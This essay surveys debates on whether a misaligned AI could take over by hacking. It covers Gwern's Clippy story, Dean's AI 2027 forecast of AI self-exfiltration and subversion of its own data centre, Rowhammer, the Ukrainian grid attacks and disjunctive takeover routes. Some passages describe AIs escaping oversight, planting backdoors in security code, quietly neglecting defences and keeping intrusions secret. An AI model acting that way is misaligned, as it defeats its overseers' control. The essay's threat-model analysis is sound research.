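Specific claims let readers check the story. In the LessWrong discussion of *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a cryptography researcher objected to the flaw in the story's currency, which relies on zero-knowledge proofs. These proofs let someone show that a payment is valid without revealing its details. The researcher said that practical systems use whole numbers for this, and that nobody uses floating-point arithmetic, as the story's currency does, because it would turn a one-second proof into one that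 takes minutes or hours. Gwern answered that cryptocurrency projects make bad decisions all the time, and that one of them even counted in base three. The researcher is probably right about this flaw, but Clippy needs only a flaw in some currency, and the thefts of millions that Gwern mentions show that such flaws exist.

Another reader asked what Clippy would do once it controlled the internet, since making new machines takes factories and an open attack might frighten people into switching everything off. PoignardAzur agreed that the ending was weak, and thought people could shut down internet exchanges and major data centres in a few minutes. In reply, Gwern pointed to the story's nuclear war and to plagues made by gene-synthesis companies, and said that Russia had not managed to cut off Ukraine's internet. PoignardAzur then granted that Clippy could kill everyone, but doubted that it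 would survive for long afterwards, because it would have only the robots already built to run power stations and mines. Better hacking wouldn't settle this dispute, which is about factories and electricity.

### Would specialised systems find the flaws first?

Another critic disputed that valuable flaws would still be there for Clippy to find. The critic argued that if a general AI can discover new exploits, AIs built only for that purpose should have discovered the same ones earlier. By the time Clippy arrived, other people's malicious software would already be running on the easily hacked machines, and the owners of the rest would have patched theirs. The critic applied the same reasoning to the cryptocurrency, since anyone able to find a flaw worth hundreds of millions of dollars has a strong reason to look for it.

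Defenders of the story replied that general systems sometimes beat specialised ones. GPT-2, a general language model from 2019, outperformed programs built for particular language tasks. They also argued that flaws aren't always fixed once they are found. Companies sell zero-days to governments, which keep them secret so that they go on working, and this leaves the flaws open to other intruders. One defender added that an AI only slightly better than existing hackers could surely find one new flaw and hijack a couple of servers. That is easy to believe, but it covers only Clippy's escape, since a worm on a billion devices requires a much rarer flaw.

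The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. One defender agreed that a model of Clippy's size, trained only to find exploits, would be better at it than Clippy. The dispute was over whether such models would exist by then. A company can spread the cost of a general model over many uses, so it can afford to train one much larger than any specialised rival. On that view, the first model of Clippy's size might be general. The same defender conceded that Gwern's version is somewhat implausible, because a single engineer trains Clippy at a time when no comparable specialised models seem to exist.

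In Gwern's story, a treaty makes developers report very large training runs, and Clippy's run stays below the limit. The treaty explains why few larger models exist, but not the lack of specialised models of the same size, which would also be under the limit.

### Security levels in the AI 2027 forecast

Dean's forecast is the main counterexample to the complaint that these stories never give details. It follows OpenBrain and DeepCent, made-up names for whichever American and Chinese companies lead, to December 2027 in the branch of *AI 2027* where they race each other.

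Dean starts from five classes of attacker that RAND, an American research organisation, defined in 2024. The first is a hobbyist with up to $1,000 and several days. The third is a criminal group or similar team of about ten experienced professionals, with up to $1 million and several months. The fourth is an ordinary operation by a state agency, with about 100 people, $10 million and a year. The fifth is a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with about 1,000 people, up to $1 billion and several years. In Dean's version, a company reaches the security level for a class if it has a 95% chance of stopping an attacker of that class from stealing its best model's weights in under two months.

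This definition specifies a target, an attacker, a time limit and a success rate. The risk of a breach also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose agencies of the fourth class attack a company at level four, and each attack has an independent 5% chance of success. After 14 attacks, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. By RAND's count, states carry out more than 100 operations of this class every year, though only some would target an AI company.

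A second scale covers research secrets, which are harder to protect. Stealing a model means moving terabytes, but the ideas may fit in a kilobyte, which an employee can memorize. Dean thinks a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might have been enough to get them at the time of writing.

In the story, China steals OpenBrain's best model in early 2027, when the company's weights are protected at security level three. Level three doesn't guarantee protection against a state, so the theft fits Dean's definitions. The US government finds out within a month and helps OpenBrain tighten its security, which reaches level five by the end of the year.

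Dean's figures make Clippy's escape look worse. Dean calculates that a thief would have to extract five terabytes a month to take OpenBrain's model in two months in April 2027. At that rate, Clippy's 50 terabytes would take ten months. The main step towards level three is restricting fast connections out of data centres, which MoogleBook evidently hasn't done.

### How Dean forecasts hacking ability

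Dean measures an AI's ability by its hacking horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time at no greater cost than humans. Task length is the working time a top team of five professionals would need. Dean then estimates the chance that OpenBrain's best AI could achieve partial subversion, full subversion or self-exfiltration. Partial subversion means running unmonitored work on some of its data centre's computers, which humans can't recover without shutting them down entirely. Full subversion means controlling a whole cluster of computers, including the controls for switching them off, so that humans would have to intervene physically. Self-exfiltration means storing a copy of itself outside the buildings where its overseers meant it to stay.

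| Date | Weights security level | Hacking horizon | Partial subversion | Full subversion | Self-exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 | 10 minutes | <1% | <1% | <1% |
| December 2025 | 2 | 50 minutes | <1% | <1% | <1% |
| December 2026 | 3 | 5 hours | 1% | <1% | <1% |
| April 2027 | 3 | 24 hours | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| August 2027 | 4 | 400 hours | 30% | 10% | 4% |
| December 2027 | 5 | 200,000 hours | 80% | 50% | 30% |

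The early horizons have some basis in measurement. Cybench is a set of 40 problems from professional hacking competitions, and the fastest human teams' recorded times range from two minutes to 25 hours per problem. The scores are partly guesswork, because Dean estimates what companies' unreleased models could do and expects them to be ahead of public ones. Dean fits a logistic curve, which climbs steeply and then flattens near 100%, and projects that OpenBrain's score will rise from 40% in December 2024 to 100% two years later.

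Turning a score into a horizon takes more judgement. A model that solves even the 25-hour problems gets a horizon of only five hours, because competition organisers choose problems that have a solution. Dean supposes that a team on a real job would try about five approaches of equal length before one worked. This factor of five is reasonable, but nobody measured it.

The benchmark can't be used after December 2026, since no score can exceed 100%. For later dates, Dean ties the horizon to another forecast in *AI 2027*, of how much AI speeds up AI research, and assumes that hacking ability rises with it. The forecast speed-up grows from 2 times to 1,000 times during 2027. With this method, the horizon doubles about every 24 days, compared with about every five months before the end of 2026. A reader who doubts the thousandfold speed-up has no other reason to believe the 200,000-hour figure.

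Dean also converts the horizon into a number of hackers. The August 2027 horizon is 400 hours for a team of five, or 2,000 hours of work, which is as much as 250 people do in an eight-hour day. But Dean defines the number of hackers using tasks that the AI completes 95% of the time, and the horizon using tasks it completes half the time. The forecast doesn't correct for this difference, so 250 is probably too high.

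### The AI's chance of controlling its own servers

The percentages come mainly from a poll. On 23 January 2025, ten people took part in a forecasting session on Zoom run by FAR.Labs, with a response rate of 90%. In one question, they considered an AI that does automated research in a data centre at security level four. They estimated how long a hacking task it would have to be capable of before it could find exploits in its own server and take root control, meaning full administrator's rights. Their combined answer was a task of 271 days, and 303 days for getting out of the data centre past the humans' protections.

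Dean rounds both to about a year of work, or 3,000 hours, which OpenBrain's AI reaches around October 2027. Dean gives an AI at that threshold a roughly 50% chance of self-exfiltration, then lowers the figure for better security. DeepCent's AI, for example, has a horizon of 4,000 hours in December 2027, which would imply a 50% chance, but Dean cuts this to 10% because DeepCent has reached security level five by then. The size of the cut is set by judgement rather than by formula. The chance stays above zero because an AI working inside the data centre may notice mistakes in the data centre's defences, and may have written much of the security code itself, with backdoors.

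An earlier, larger poll was held at a FAR.Labs workshop in Berkeley on 16 November 2024. Of the 30 participants, 27 answered, and 21 of them agreed that a state would most likely steal an American company's best model before 2030. Only six thought a government with a budget of over $100 billion could bring a whole AI project to level five in less than six months. Both polls were anonymous and recorded what some security professionals believed. People who attend AI security workshops probably worry about model theft more than their colleagues, and nobody in either poll had seen an AI with a horizon of 271 days.

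Dean sometimes keeps the story's version of events when it differs from the smaller poll's results. Participants gave a 41.5% chance that a computing cluster as large as OpenAI's planned Stargate would reach level five before 2028. Dean has OpenBrain reach it at the end of 2027, arguing that AI progress and government involvement are faster in the story than people expect. This keeps the story consistent, but it means the poll doesn't support this step.

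Dean's percentages still lack a time limit. An 80% chance of partial subversion could refer to one attempt in an afternoon or to months of trying, and an AI with those odds in an afternoon would be a much better hacker than one that needed months.

Precise figures make mistakes easier to find. Rohin Shah, of the superhuman-hacker paper, pointed out after publication that DeepCent reaches level three slightly earlier in the supplement than in the main story. Dean agreed but left the figures unchanged because the gap is small. In another mistake, a footnote's sabotage example has China slowing American AI research by 10% in August 2027, while the forecast's own table lists 3%.

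The sabotage forecast is the strongest evidence that Dean doesn't give hacking whatever effect the plot requires. By December 2027, OpenBrain's AI has a horizon 50 times as long as DeepCent's, and both sides have spent the year attacking each other. The attacks slow China's AI research by 40%. DeepCent keeps working because it has isolated its staff and cut its computers off from outside networks. Dean tentatively expects the advantage to shift towards the defenders in 2028.

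### Which stories the objection fits

The objection fits Karnofsky's worldwide infiltration best, because he gives it no method, duration or chance of success, and he offers the essay as an argument that AIs could really win. The missing detail weakens his argument less than it might, because infiltration is one of several routes he lists. Shah and colleagues give even less detail about their superhuman hacker, but they don't claim that their story is likely. Anyone who quoted it as evidence that an AI could rob the world's banks would be misusing it.

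The complaint that these stories lack detail doesn't apply to Gwern's until the missiles launch. Its weakness is that Clippy needs the website, the currency, the Linux bug and the drones all to go its way within days, and Gwern gives readers no way to judge how likely that is. In Clymer's story and the Sable story, important break-ins happen at the company that built the AI. These are easier to believe than break-ins at an outside network because the AI starts inside the company.

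Dean gives targets, times and odds, so the version of the objection that says authors never do this fails here. A critic of *AI 2027* has to argue that the odds are wrong, and can start with the ten people on Zoom or the change of method after 2026. Dean's order of difficulty is also a useful check on the other stories. Dean rates OpenBrain's AI in December 2027 as more likely to take over its own data centre than to get a copy out of it, whereas Clippy gets out on its first night and does so more easily than it does anything else.

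Even Dean's forecast covers only AI companies. It has no estimate for breaking into an army's command system or a national power grid. Neither Gwern nor Karnofsky gives one either, although some of their plots depend on disabling opponents of that kind.

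## What makes real intrusions fail or take time?

How hard it is to break into an army's command system depends on how engineers designed it. A pseudonymous engineer, anonymousaisafety, made this point in a 2022 LessWrong discussion where other users were treating hacking as a single, general power. They were discussing an imaginary network that would watch for rogue AIs and fire electromagnetic pulses at the computers running them. One user suggested that an AI could probably hack any such network, because the network would need complicated software and a lot of outside information. The engineer asked whether hacking it would mean keeping it from raising the alarm, making it raise a false one, deleting a log entry as hackers do in films, or even turning off the power.

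The other user replied that the AI would have to keep the alarm silent while the pulses could still stop it. In that time it could move to shielded computers, or fake the signals confirming that a pulse had fired. This gave the AI a goal and a deadline, so the two users could argue about whether a particular design would let it succeed.

The engineer claimed to have spent a career working on hardware and software systems. This is unverified, so the engineer's arguments have to rest on their reasoning alone.

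### What can the attacker control?

Engineers judge a system's security by asking what an attacker can control. If the answer is nothing, the system isn't vulnerable, however clever the attacker is. Somebody who can touch the machine controls almost everything, since they can take out the hard drive and read it on another computer, so guards and locked doors are part of computer security. A remote intruder has to either get the target to run a program, perhaps by hiding it in a document, or send network traffic that the target's software mishandles.

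Both methods can work on an office computer, because its users open attachments and visit websites, and its programs check the internet for updates. The makers of a controller for safety-critical equipment can block both methods. They can store its program in memory that the device cannot rewrite, and leave out any means of running another program. They can also make it accept only short messages in a fixed format, encrypted with a key the intruder doesn't have. The engineer thinks people can already build effectively unhackable devices like this without help from a superhuman AI.

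These restrictions limit the device to one job, and someone has to go to it to change its program. An army can't run all its planning, messages and supplies on such devices, so it also owns many ordinary computers.

### What a Rowhammer attack needs

People who think a good enough hacker can get into anything often cite attacks on hardware. The engineer's main example is Rowhammer, in which a program accesses parts of a computer's memory so often that nearby bits flip from one to zero or back. If the right bit flips, an ordinary user might gain an administrator's rights. By the engineer's account, the attack works only under these conditions:

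- The attacker knows exactly which hardware and software the target uses.
- The attacker knows which bit to flip and where it is in memory.
- The target runs the attacker's code.
- That code runs without interruption for minutes or even days.
- The target doesn't check and repair its memory quickly enough to undo the damage. If the memory corrects its own errors, the attacker also has to know which method it uses.
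- No other computers are doing the same work and comparing results.
- The target doesn't crash, although flipping bits near the right place usually makes it do so.

A Rowhammer attack requires running code on the target. Researchers who demonstrate it remotely often use web browsers, which run scripts from the sites people visit, or rented cloud computers, which run customers' programs. Neither route works against a device that runs only its built-in program. But the AIs in takeover stories usually start in large data centres, where they may well be writing and running code already, so the requirement protects an AI company much less than it protects a satellite.

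More skill would help meet some of the other conditions. A spy can find out which hardware the target uses, and a better programmer may aim more accurately. Thinking faster helps less, because the target's memory limits how quickly the bits flip.

Several computers that check one another are a harder obstacle. Suppose three computers vote on every result, and an attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the wanted flip in each one, independently of the others. To win the vote, the attacker needs the same flip in at least two of them at once. The chance of that is

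3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003,

or about 1 in 330,000. Failed attempts may also crash a machine or reveal themselves when the computers disagree. The vote doesn't protect against a flaw in the program itself, though, because all three computers would run the same program and make the same mistake.

Nethammer, a variant of Rowhammer, works by flooding the target with network traffic and doesn't require running code on it. But the attacker can't choose which bits flip, and a network switch that limits the traffic stops the attack. The engineer pointed out that eight years after Rowhammer was discovered, researchers had reproduced the attack dozens of times but nobody knew of a real intrusion that used it. The engineer admitted that someone could have used it secretly.

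### Complicated systems and untrusted input

The other user agreed that simple devices can be unhackable, such as a machine that only plays tic-tac-toe. But a network that looks for rogue AIs has to read huge amounts of traffic, some of it written by the AIs it is looking for. It can't accept only short messages in a fixed format. Reading such varied material takes complicated software, which is likely to have flaws.

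The engineer assumed that an intruder might get into the computers that read the traffic, and planned to limit what the intruder could do from there. Those computers would have no direct link to the central machine. A small separate device would pass on their alerts and let them fill in only a few fields, such as where the suspicious traffic came from. The central machine would receive a signal from each computer about 100 times a second, so it could detect a crash. A person would review every alert before anyone acted on it.

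With this design, an intruder could send false alerts or hold back real ones but would have great difficulty reaching the central machine. But the rogue AI needs to hold back real alerts. The engineer noted that it might not have to hack anything, because imperfect detection software could miss it.

The other user also worried about updates to the detection software. Detecting rogue AIs is so difficult that the software would need constant improvement, and the AI could attack the people who write the updates. Without updates, the software would have to be right the first time. This argument is strong because hackers have attacked through updates before, including in Ukraine in 2017. The engineer is probably right that no remote intruder could reach some machines, but systems that do complicated work on untrusted input remain exposed.

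### Do published exploits exaggerate the danger?

Thane Ruthenis later made a stronger claim on his LessWrong page for short posts. He thinks it is nearly impossible for anyone but a superintelligence to build a complicated system that could withstand a superintelligent attack. He argues that engineers tend to secure a system one layer at a time, while an attack can combine several layers. For example, a program can vary the speed of a hard drive so that a nearby microphone picks up data from a computer with no network connection. People checking the software and the room separately would see an oddly behaving drive and a microphone, but not the connection between them.

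The example is weaker than it first appears, because the attacker must already have a program on the isolated computer and a microphone beside it. The trick extracts data but doesn't help anyone break in. The example still shows why checking each part separately isn't enough.

A commenter replied that published exploits are a biased sample. Security researchers earn money and attention by showing that an attack works, and journalists have no story when it doesn't. People also hear little about organisations that a virus never reached. Suppose hackers make 1,000 attempts and 20 succeed. If half the successes become public but only 1 in 100 failures does, people hear about 10 successes and roughly 10 failures, so a 2% success rate looks like 50%.

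There is also a bias in the other direction, because intelligence agencies hide their successes and some victims never discover an intrusion. Neither bias settles Ruthenis's claim, which is about flaws that people haven't found but a superintelligence could. The commenter still expected an uncontrolled, misaligned superintelligence to win eventually, but thought that even a short delay could matter when AI is improving quickly.

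### Speed, intensity and control

Records of individual operations avoid some of this bias, because they show what went wrong as well as what worked. Lennart Maschmeyer, a researcher at ETH Zürich, uses such records in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) to explain why state hacking so often achieves less than people expect. The paper describes hacking as subversion, in which the attacker secretly turns an opponent's own systems against it. Secrecy matters because defenders who discover the attacker can remove their access.

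He argues that an attacker has to trade three things off against one another:

- Speed depends on how long the operation takes from the start of preparation to its effects.
- Intensity combines how badly it affects each target with how many targets it affects.
- Control covers both the systems the attacker has entered and the effects of the attack.

Attackers who hurry have less time to study the target, so they make more mistakes. If they enter more systems, more victims might notice. Avoiding unwanted damage takes longer and usually means choosing fewer targets.

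Maschmeyer tested the idea on five operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017, using interviews, leaked documents and technical reports. Investigators attribute four of them to Sandworm, a group they link to Russian military intelligence. He expected the trade-off to be weakest in Ukraine because Russia had much more capable hackers, had spies inside Ukrainian institutions, and knew the industrial equipment well. The table also includes Stuxnet as a comparison.

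| Operation | Preparation | Effect | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | 5 years | Sabotaged centrifuges in Iran | An antivirus company found it in June 2010 |
| Ukrainian election, 2014 | 2–3 months | Disrupted the election commission's computers | Staff restored them from backups before the vote |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Cut power to 230,000 people | Staff restored power within 6 hours |
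| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Shut down a substation near Kyiv | Staff restored power in 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Destroyed data on about 500,000 computers in Ukraine | It spread to dozens of other countries |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Disrupted about 200 targets | Victims could recover their data |

Stuxnet's makers gave up speed to carefully design an attack on one plant. Even after five years of work, they did not have complete control of the program. It spread far beyond the plant, apparently by accident, which is how a company in Belarus found it.

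### The attacks on Ukraine's power grid

The 2015 blackout in Ukraine began with emails sent to energy company staff in May 2014. After somebody opened an attachment about the country's railways, the hackers took five months to reach the systems that control the physical equipment, and another fourteen to learn how to use them. On 23 December 2015 they disconnected about 30 substations while flooding the companies' phone lines with calls. Ninety minutes later they tried to delete the data on the affected computers.

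Staff restored power by switching to manual control. The outage cut about 0.015% of Ukraine's daily electricity use. All the companies had discovered the intrusion months earlier, but none had acted on it, so Maschmeyer credits the hackers' success mainly to luck. The companies had left open a path from their staff's email to the substations.

Sandworm spent another year preparing a more ambitious attack on the grid in Kyiv. In theory, its new malware could have damaged equipment and caused blackouts lasting several days. But the hackers didn't notice that the control system reversed network addresses, so many of their commands made no sense. They did shut down a substation shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, though the company had learned from the year before and switched to manual control much faster.

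### Fast worms

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. The SQL Slammer worm spread across the internet within minutes, but its makers had little control over where it went. NotPetya is a more useful example of this trade-off between speed and control because there is better evidence of what the attackers wanted.

Sandworm built NotPetya by adapting existing malware, then hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, a popular Ukrainian accounting program. M.E.Doc's maker had not updated its own server since February 2013. Customers received the infected update on 22 June 2017, and the hackers activated it five days later. By then it could spread from each customer's computer to others on the same network. The damage reduced Ukraine's economic output for the year by about 0.5%, a larger effect than any of the other operations had.

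NotPetya also hit the Russian state oil company Rosneft, and the United States responded with sanctions on Russia. One security company concluded that the hackers had underestimated how far NotPetya would spread. For BadRabbit, the hackers reused much of the code but made the damage reversible and required victims to click on a fake software update. Preparation took twice as long, and the attack reached only about 200 targets.

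These results support Maschmeyer's trade-off less neatly than he suggests. The 2016 grid attack took longer to prepare than the 2015 one and did less damage, so to make it fit he has to count the damage the malware could have done. NotPetya was quick and had by far the greatest effect, so it fits only because the attackers lost control of it. There are only five Ukrainian cases, and the same group carried out four of them. Still, they show that skilled hackers with years to prepare made basic mistakes, and that victims often recovered within hours.

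Healey, who helped set up the first military cyber command in 1998, doubts in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022) that the trade-off is specific to hacking, since Second World War bomber commanders faced much the same choices. Healey also thinks secrecy is a fourth quantity that attackers can trade away. For example, the Chinese hackers who broke into more than 30,000 Exchange email servers made little attempt to hide, which let them work faster and reach more victims.

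He also argues that studies of attacks on single targets underestimate hacking, because a single operation can open thousands of networks. Russian hackers got access to 18,000 organisations through software made by SolarWinds, though they exploited only a little over a hundred. Maschmeyer (2022) replies in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that hacking becomes less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. If that is right, it matters a great deal for takeover stories, because the AI's goal in them is about as important as a goal can be. But an AI that nobody suspects might not be in a hurry.

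### What would a more capable intruder gain?

Maschmeyer's trade-off between speed, damage and control holds when everything else is equal. A more skilled attacker could do better than Sandworm on all three, but would still have to give up some of one to get more of another. He allows that hackers who are both exceptionally skilled and exceptionally lucky might escape the trade-off. An advanced AI might have the skill, but it would still need the luck.

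The hackers behind the Ukraine attacks spent much of their preparation time learning. An AI that already understood industrial control systems would not need fourteen months to learn how to operate a substation, and its copies could study many power companies at the same time. It would also be less likely to miss the reversed addresses, particularly if it could test the malware on similar equipment first. It would still need details of each company's own network, some of which it could get only by entering that network or stealing them. The 19 and 31 months these hackers needed are therefore a poor guide to how long an advanced AI would take.

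Manual control is a different kind of obstacle, because even a better hacker can't remotely operate a switch that only works by hand. More copies of the AI could help indirectly by disconnecting hundreds of substations at once, since the power companies might not have enough staff to visit them all. But security specialists who studied the 2016 malware thought it would be very difficult to use it to damage equipment at scale. Even a blackout of several days would help a takeover only if the AI used the time to do something with a more lasting effect.

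Detection becomes harder to avoid as the number of targets grows. If each break-in has an independent chance *d* of alerting a defender who acts on it, the chance that *n* break-ins all stay secret is

(1 − *d*)ⁿ.

If each break-in has a 1% chance of being discovered, an attacker has about a 37% chance of keeping 100 break-ins secret, but only about a 0.004% chance with 1,000. To have a 37% chance with 1,000, the attacker must cut the risk per break-in to 0.1%. An AI that runs more copies of itself can attack more targets, but this makes discovery more likely unless it also gets better at hiding. These figures treat each break-in as independent, when in practice one defender can warn the others what to look for. But a defender can also find an intruder and do nothing, as happened at the Ukrainian power companies.

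Secrecy matters most before the final attack. Once an AI strikes openly, it can stop hiding and move faster, as the hackers who attacked the Exchange servers did. It would also have less reason than Russia to fear sanctions or damage to bystanders. But it would still need some control over the damage, because a worm that destroyed data as indiscriminately as NotPetya could disable the data centres and power companies that the AI depends on.

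### Would AI help the defenders as much?

All these cases involve human defenders. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in a July 2025 essay that *AI 2027* gives its leading AI enormous new abilities while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay on LessWrong in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* and answered it point by point.

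Buterin thinks cybersecurity will favour defenders in the long run. At first, an attacker with the only superintelligent bug finder would find many flaws. But if developers have similar tools, they can search their code before releasing it, and eventually few flaws will remain in the programs that matter most. He expects mistakes to persist where people can't say precisely what they want a program to do, and in less important software, where companies would rather add features than remove bugs. He doesn't think either exception applies to the systems that keep people alive.

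Buterin's evidence includes a graph of falling error rates in carefully written code, taken from a survey he had an AI tool compile. That is weak support for a forecast, and he acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most cybersecurity experts. His better argument starts from the scenario in *AI 2027*, which imagines a hundred million superintelligent copies thinking thousands of times faster than people. If they couldn't write secure code, he says, superintelligence would be much less powerful than *AI 2027* assumes.

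Kokotajlo replies that the copies could write secure code but might not want to. If the first superintelligences are misaligned and nobody else has comparable ones, people will depend on those AIs for defence. The AIs could then quietly neglect whatever would stop a takeover. Kokotajlo thinks even a well-intentioned rival would probably lose if it were six months behind. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, thinks the more important question is whether humans will be able to tell which AIs are aligned. He thinks a superintelligence could probably prevent them from learning how, but an AI that is only somewhat superhuman might have serious difficulty doing so.

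Tom Davidson, another commenter, suggested a way to catch an AI that neglects defence. A company could ask it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own list. If the AI missed an excellent idea, that would be some evidence against it. Kokotajlo doubted that employees would ever agree on whether the AI was hostile or had merely made different choices from theirs. His doubt is reasonable, since experts often disagree about priorities in good faith. Davidson's test would work better on code than on project lists, because people can check whether a particular flaw exists.

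Kokotajlo also said that secure networks wouldn't be enough, because even if France's power grid could resist superintelligent hacking, the country would still have to defeat an army of robots built by the AI. This argument is about manufacturing and war rather than hacking, so it may be a good defence of *AI 2027* as a whole, but it doesn't show that the AI could hack the grid. He conceded that real events would probably be messier than the scenario, and that defenders would have more time to prepare if AI progress were slower.

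Eliezer Yudkowsky questioned whether defenders would use the time they had. He asked why, if defensive AI always stays ahead, nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of delusions encouraged by other AIs. NotPetya supports his doubt, because it spread from a server whose owner had not installed available updates for more than four years.

### The evidence from 2026

Buterin has since put more weight on formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program meets its specification. According to Bankless' *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer*, he argued in May 2026 that AI could make software safer by helping with such proofs. A proof can rule out whole classes of mistakes, but it depends on its assumptions. For example, a proof that assumes memory keeps whatever the program stores there doesn't cover Rowhammer. In September,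 Crowdfund Insider reported that he was still optimistic about cybersecurity in the long term and saw the transition as the main problem.

The transition has started with a large improvement in attack tools. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that found thousands of serious zero-days. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an essay from the American policy institute CSIS, gives the model's success rate as 72.4% for developing working exploits, not for completing whole intrusions. Many of Mythos's most powerful exploits combined several vulnerabilities, and CSIS notes that defenders have a chance to detect the attacker at each step.

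Finding flaws quickly also helps defenders if they can fix them in time. Attackers now start looking for vulnerable computers within minutes after a flaw is announced publicly. CSIS recommends that defenders use AI to install fixes faster, divide up their networks, and limit what each account can do, so that one missed flaw doesn't let an intruder in everywhere. This is close to the engineer's advice to assume that attackers will get into some computers.

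Better code would do little about stolen passwords. CSIS reports that 82% of the intrusions detected in 2025 used no malware, and that many attackers logged in with real accounts. It also cites a Microsoft finding that people were 4.5 times as likely to click on phishing emails written by AI as on traditional ones. Buterin's long-term argument is about flaws in software, so it leaves out stolen passwords, one of the most common ways attackers get in.

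Most of the criminals and states that CSIS describes used AI to carry out familiar attacks faster and more cheaply. In an attack on nine Mexican government agencies, one person used AI tools to search hundreds of servers and improve exploits, but still directed every stage. CSIS concluded that fully autonomous attacks were still largely an aspiration, but that judgement became outdated in July 2026, when AI agents carried out an intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face.

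Defenders won't all benefit equally either. Healey thinks only a small minority of organisations can afford defences based on AI. *The Dual-Use Gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar point about small teams, local governments and volunteers who maintain free software. An attacker can try the same method on thousands of weak targets, while each defender has to make a fix work on their own mixture of old and new programs. Armies and power companies are among those most likely to get the new tools early, although the Ukrainian cases show that even the owners of a power grid may be careless about security.

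## Does the argument need a particular route?

Some defenders of takeover stories accept that real intrusions are slow and often fail, but think this hardly matters. They argue that an AI far more capable than people would look for whatever worked, so showing that one break-in is difficult rules out only one option. Some base this any-route reply on an analogy with chess, others on the combined probability of many separate routes.

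### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky explains the chess analogy in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He can't guess which move Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, will make against a weaker grandmaster, but he expects Kasparov to win. He is predicting the kind of position in which the game will end. He could be wrong, because Kasparov has lost or drawn in a vast number of the possible final positions.

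Yudkowsky's other example is a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident they will arrive. To be confident of that, he needs to know that his friend wants to get there, plans well enough, and knows the city. He calls this last condition a relation between the friend and the city.

Takeover stories start with an AI that has the goal of taking over and the ability to plan. Knowledge of the target network is harder to assume, because an AI may know some networks much better than others. An AI that works in its developer's data centre would know that network well, but it may be unfamiliar with an army's radio network. The hackers who attacked Ukraine's power grid spent fourteen months learning its networks. The AI also needs a route to its target. A remote intruder may have no way to reach a controller that runs only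 its built-in program, however well the intruder plans.

The publicity for Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, uses a stronger form of the comparison, in which superintelligences would crush humanity as easily as chess programs beat the best players. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the website Lawfare, Kraus (2025) reports that the book compares the fight to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence could use science that people haven't discovered, think thousands of times faster than they do, and copy itself within minutes.

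### The nanotechnology story as a lower bound

Yudkowsky sometimes names a route. In *AGI ruin* (2022), he describes an AI that gets access to the internet, emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, and bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds microscopic machines that spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's blood and kill everyone at the same moment.

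He calls this a "lower-bound model". A real superintelligence would presumably find something better, so a plan that a human can think of sets a minimum. If the plan would succeed with probability *p*, then

chance of success with the AI's best plan ≥ *p*.

This reasoning is sound, and it means the author doesn't have to guess the better plans. But if *p* is zero, the minimum is zero too, so the plan has to be one that could work.

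*Contra EY*, a LessWrong post from the following week, therefore asked whether an AI could destroy humanity without trial and error. Yudkowsky recalls that critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, and that he heard this less often after the AI system AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures. That is a fair point about one step, but getting from folded proteins to a working factory would take further steps.

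In Kraus's summary, Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could keep experiments to a minimum by relying on simulations and existing data, designing its technology with a margin for error, and using its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could speed up research a great deal, but doubts that it would make microscopic self-replicating factories easy to invent, especially for an AI that is only moderately superhuman. Nobody has built such a factory, so *p* remains a guess.

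What human hackers have already done gives a firmer lower bound on what an AI could do by hacking. An AI more capable than Sandworm in every relevant way should be able to disconnect 30 substations, because Sandworm did. But staff restored the power within six hours, so this lower bound is very far below a takeover.

Hacking plays only a small part in Yudkowsky's account. He lists several kinds of AI that would be too dangerous to get wrong. One has permission to build the microscopic machines. Another gets onto the internet without permission and pays a human to put the ingredients together. A third builds something smarter than itself on the computers it can hack, and a fourth manipulates people through any channel it has. Only the third clearly has to break into many computers.

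### Adding up many routes

In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, a 2018 book chapter, Kaj Sotala lists possible routes to an AI catastrophe. "Disjunctive" means that any one of several conditions is enough. An Effective Altruism Forum entry, *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, explains that a disaster that needs several conditions at once can't be more probable than the least probable of them, while a disaster that needs only one of several is at least as probable as the most probable of them.

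Sotala is answering critics who reject one premise of a takeover story and then dismiss the danger altogether. His summary of the chapter, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), lists many ways an AI might come to act freely. It might escape through a technical weakness or by manipulating someone. Its owners might release it to make money, for ethical reasons, or because they are confident it is safe. It might even stay confined and give such good advice that nobody dares to ignore it.

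Suppose there are *n* routes, each with a chance *p* of leading to takeover, and the success of one makes no other more or less likely. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If five independent routes each have a 10% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With twenty routes, it is about 88%. An author can therefore think each route unlikely and takeover likely without contradiction.

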